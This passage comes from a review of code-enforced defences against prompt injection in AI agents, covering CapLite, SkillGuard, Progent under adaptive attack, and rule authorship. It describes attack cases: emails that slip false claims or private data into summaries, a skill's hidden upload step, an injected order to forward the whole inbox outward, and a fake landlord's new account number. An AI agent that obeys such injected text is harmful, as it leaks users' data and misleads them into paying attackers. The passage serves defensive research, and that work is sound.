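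The guarantee covers whether a write happens and whom or what it affects. Injected text can still change what the agent looks up, the date of a meeting, the text of a message and the final answer to the user. If the user asks the agent to send a colleague a summary, a hostile email could put false claims or private details in that summary. Xu and colleagues excluded one AgentDojo goal from the attack count because it requires only a sentence in the agent's answer. In their example, the agent repeated the attacker's sentence under CapLite, under Progent and with no defence.

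All of this also assumes that tools have separate, well-labelled arguments. AgentDojo's send tool has a field for the recipient, but a shell has one field for the whole command, and the recipient may be inside that command or in a script it runs. This may partly explain why the two rule-enforcement systems that INFUSE adapted to shell commands didn't measurably reduce attacks. CapLite also trusts the tools and their descriptions, so a malicious MCP provider could give a dangerous tool a harmless name.

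### SkillGuard: permissions for each skill

Phone apps declare in advance that they need the camera or the user's contacts. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to skills. Each skill comes with a manifest, a file that lists permissions such as reading files or sending data to the web. Code checks each tool call against the manifest, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. For shell commands, a small language-model agent first reads the command and any script it refers to, then works out which permissions they need.

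One test skill edits Word documents. An attacker had added a "backup" step that runs a script to upload the finished document. The manifest didn't include sending data to the web, so SkillGuard blocked the script.

Pan and colleagues tested code-enforced rules on 50 skills from the Skill-Inject dataset in Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, each running a smaller model. The success rate of attacks written to fit the skill fell from 35.3% to 20.7%, a drop of 14.7 percentage points (95% interval roughly 5 to 25). For plainly malicious attacks, it fell from 36.7% to 18.0%. The share of tasks completed also fell, from 87.1% to 80.6%, and all of that loss was in Codex.

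The remaining attacks mostly used permissions that the skill already had. An email skill needs permission to send email, and that permission didn't restrict recipients, so SkillGuard didn't stop an injected instruction to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address. Pan and colleagues suggest adding limits on domains and web addresses. Every request for a declared permission was also approved during the tests, whereas a real user might have refused some.

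In another respect, the tests favoured SkillGuard, because the researchers wrote each manifest from the clean version of the skill. In a public marketplace, the skill's publisher would write the manifest, and an attacker who publishes a document editor could declare web access along with its other permissions. The manifest would then help only if a user or the marketplace asked why a document editor needs web access.

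### An attacker who knows the defence

Most of these results come from fixed sets of attacks. Narisetty and colleagues warn that defences inside the model also looked strong on such sets, until attackers who knew how the defences worked beat most of the twelve tested more than 90% of the time.

They therefore tested Progent on AgentDojo with an adaptive attack, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to run the agent and write the policies. The attack targeted the model that proposes policy changes, which is the only part of Progent that a prompt injection can influence.

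| Condition, average of three runs | ASR | Tasks completed under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues say this is consistent with enforced rules being harder to beat than detectors, but doesn't prove it. Their rewording may have made the agent less likely to follow the injected instruction, so the low rate could reflect a weak attack. They tested only one small model and one kind of adaptive attack. They work for a company that builds agent security tools, and the study isn't peer-reviewed.

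There is still good reason to expect code enforcement to make a difference, because an email that persuades the model can't change whether an address is on a list. The attacker has to find something harmful that the rules permit, or get someone to change the rules. Narisetty and colleagues didn't test an attack made up entirely of permitted actions, and they name it as the next experiment.

### Who writes the rules

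The user knows most about who should receive what, but has to think of each rule in advance and express it in terms of tools and arguments. LivePI's researchers knew which attacks to expect, and their rules stopped every attack in their own test. General rules written without that knowledge can miss most of the harm, as the guardrails tested in SkillSafetyBench did.

A model can write rules for each task without any effort from the user, but then the user depends on its judgement again. Deriving the rules from tool definitions avoids this and works for any request, but it prevents the agent from completing many tasks. For a personal assistant, a few fixed rules on the most dangerous tools may work better than a policy for everything. A recipient check, for example, wouldn't interfere with reading, summarising or drafting. It would interrupt the user only when the agent tries to write to someone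 new, which for many people is a few times a week. No study here has measured that arrangement on a real person's mail.

### Harm that needs no forbidden action

Suppose the hostile email claims to come from the user's landlord and gives a new account number for the rent, instead of asking for the tax return. The agent includes this in its summary, as it should include any real message from the landlord. It sends nothing and changes no file, so neither a recipient check nor a sandbox applies. The user reads the summary and pays the rent to the attacker.

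The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes this kind of harm from what the system prevents, and CapLite's guarantee doesn't cover the answer either. Code could help a little by attaching the sender's address to each item in the summary, so the user has a chance to notice that the landlord is writing from a new address.
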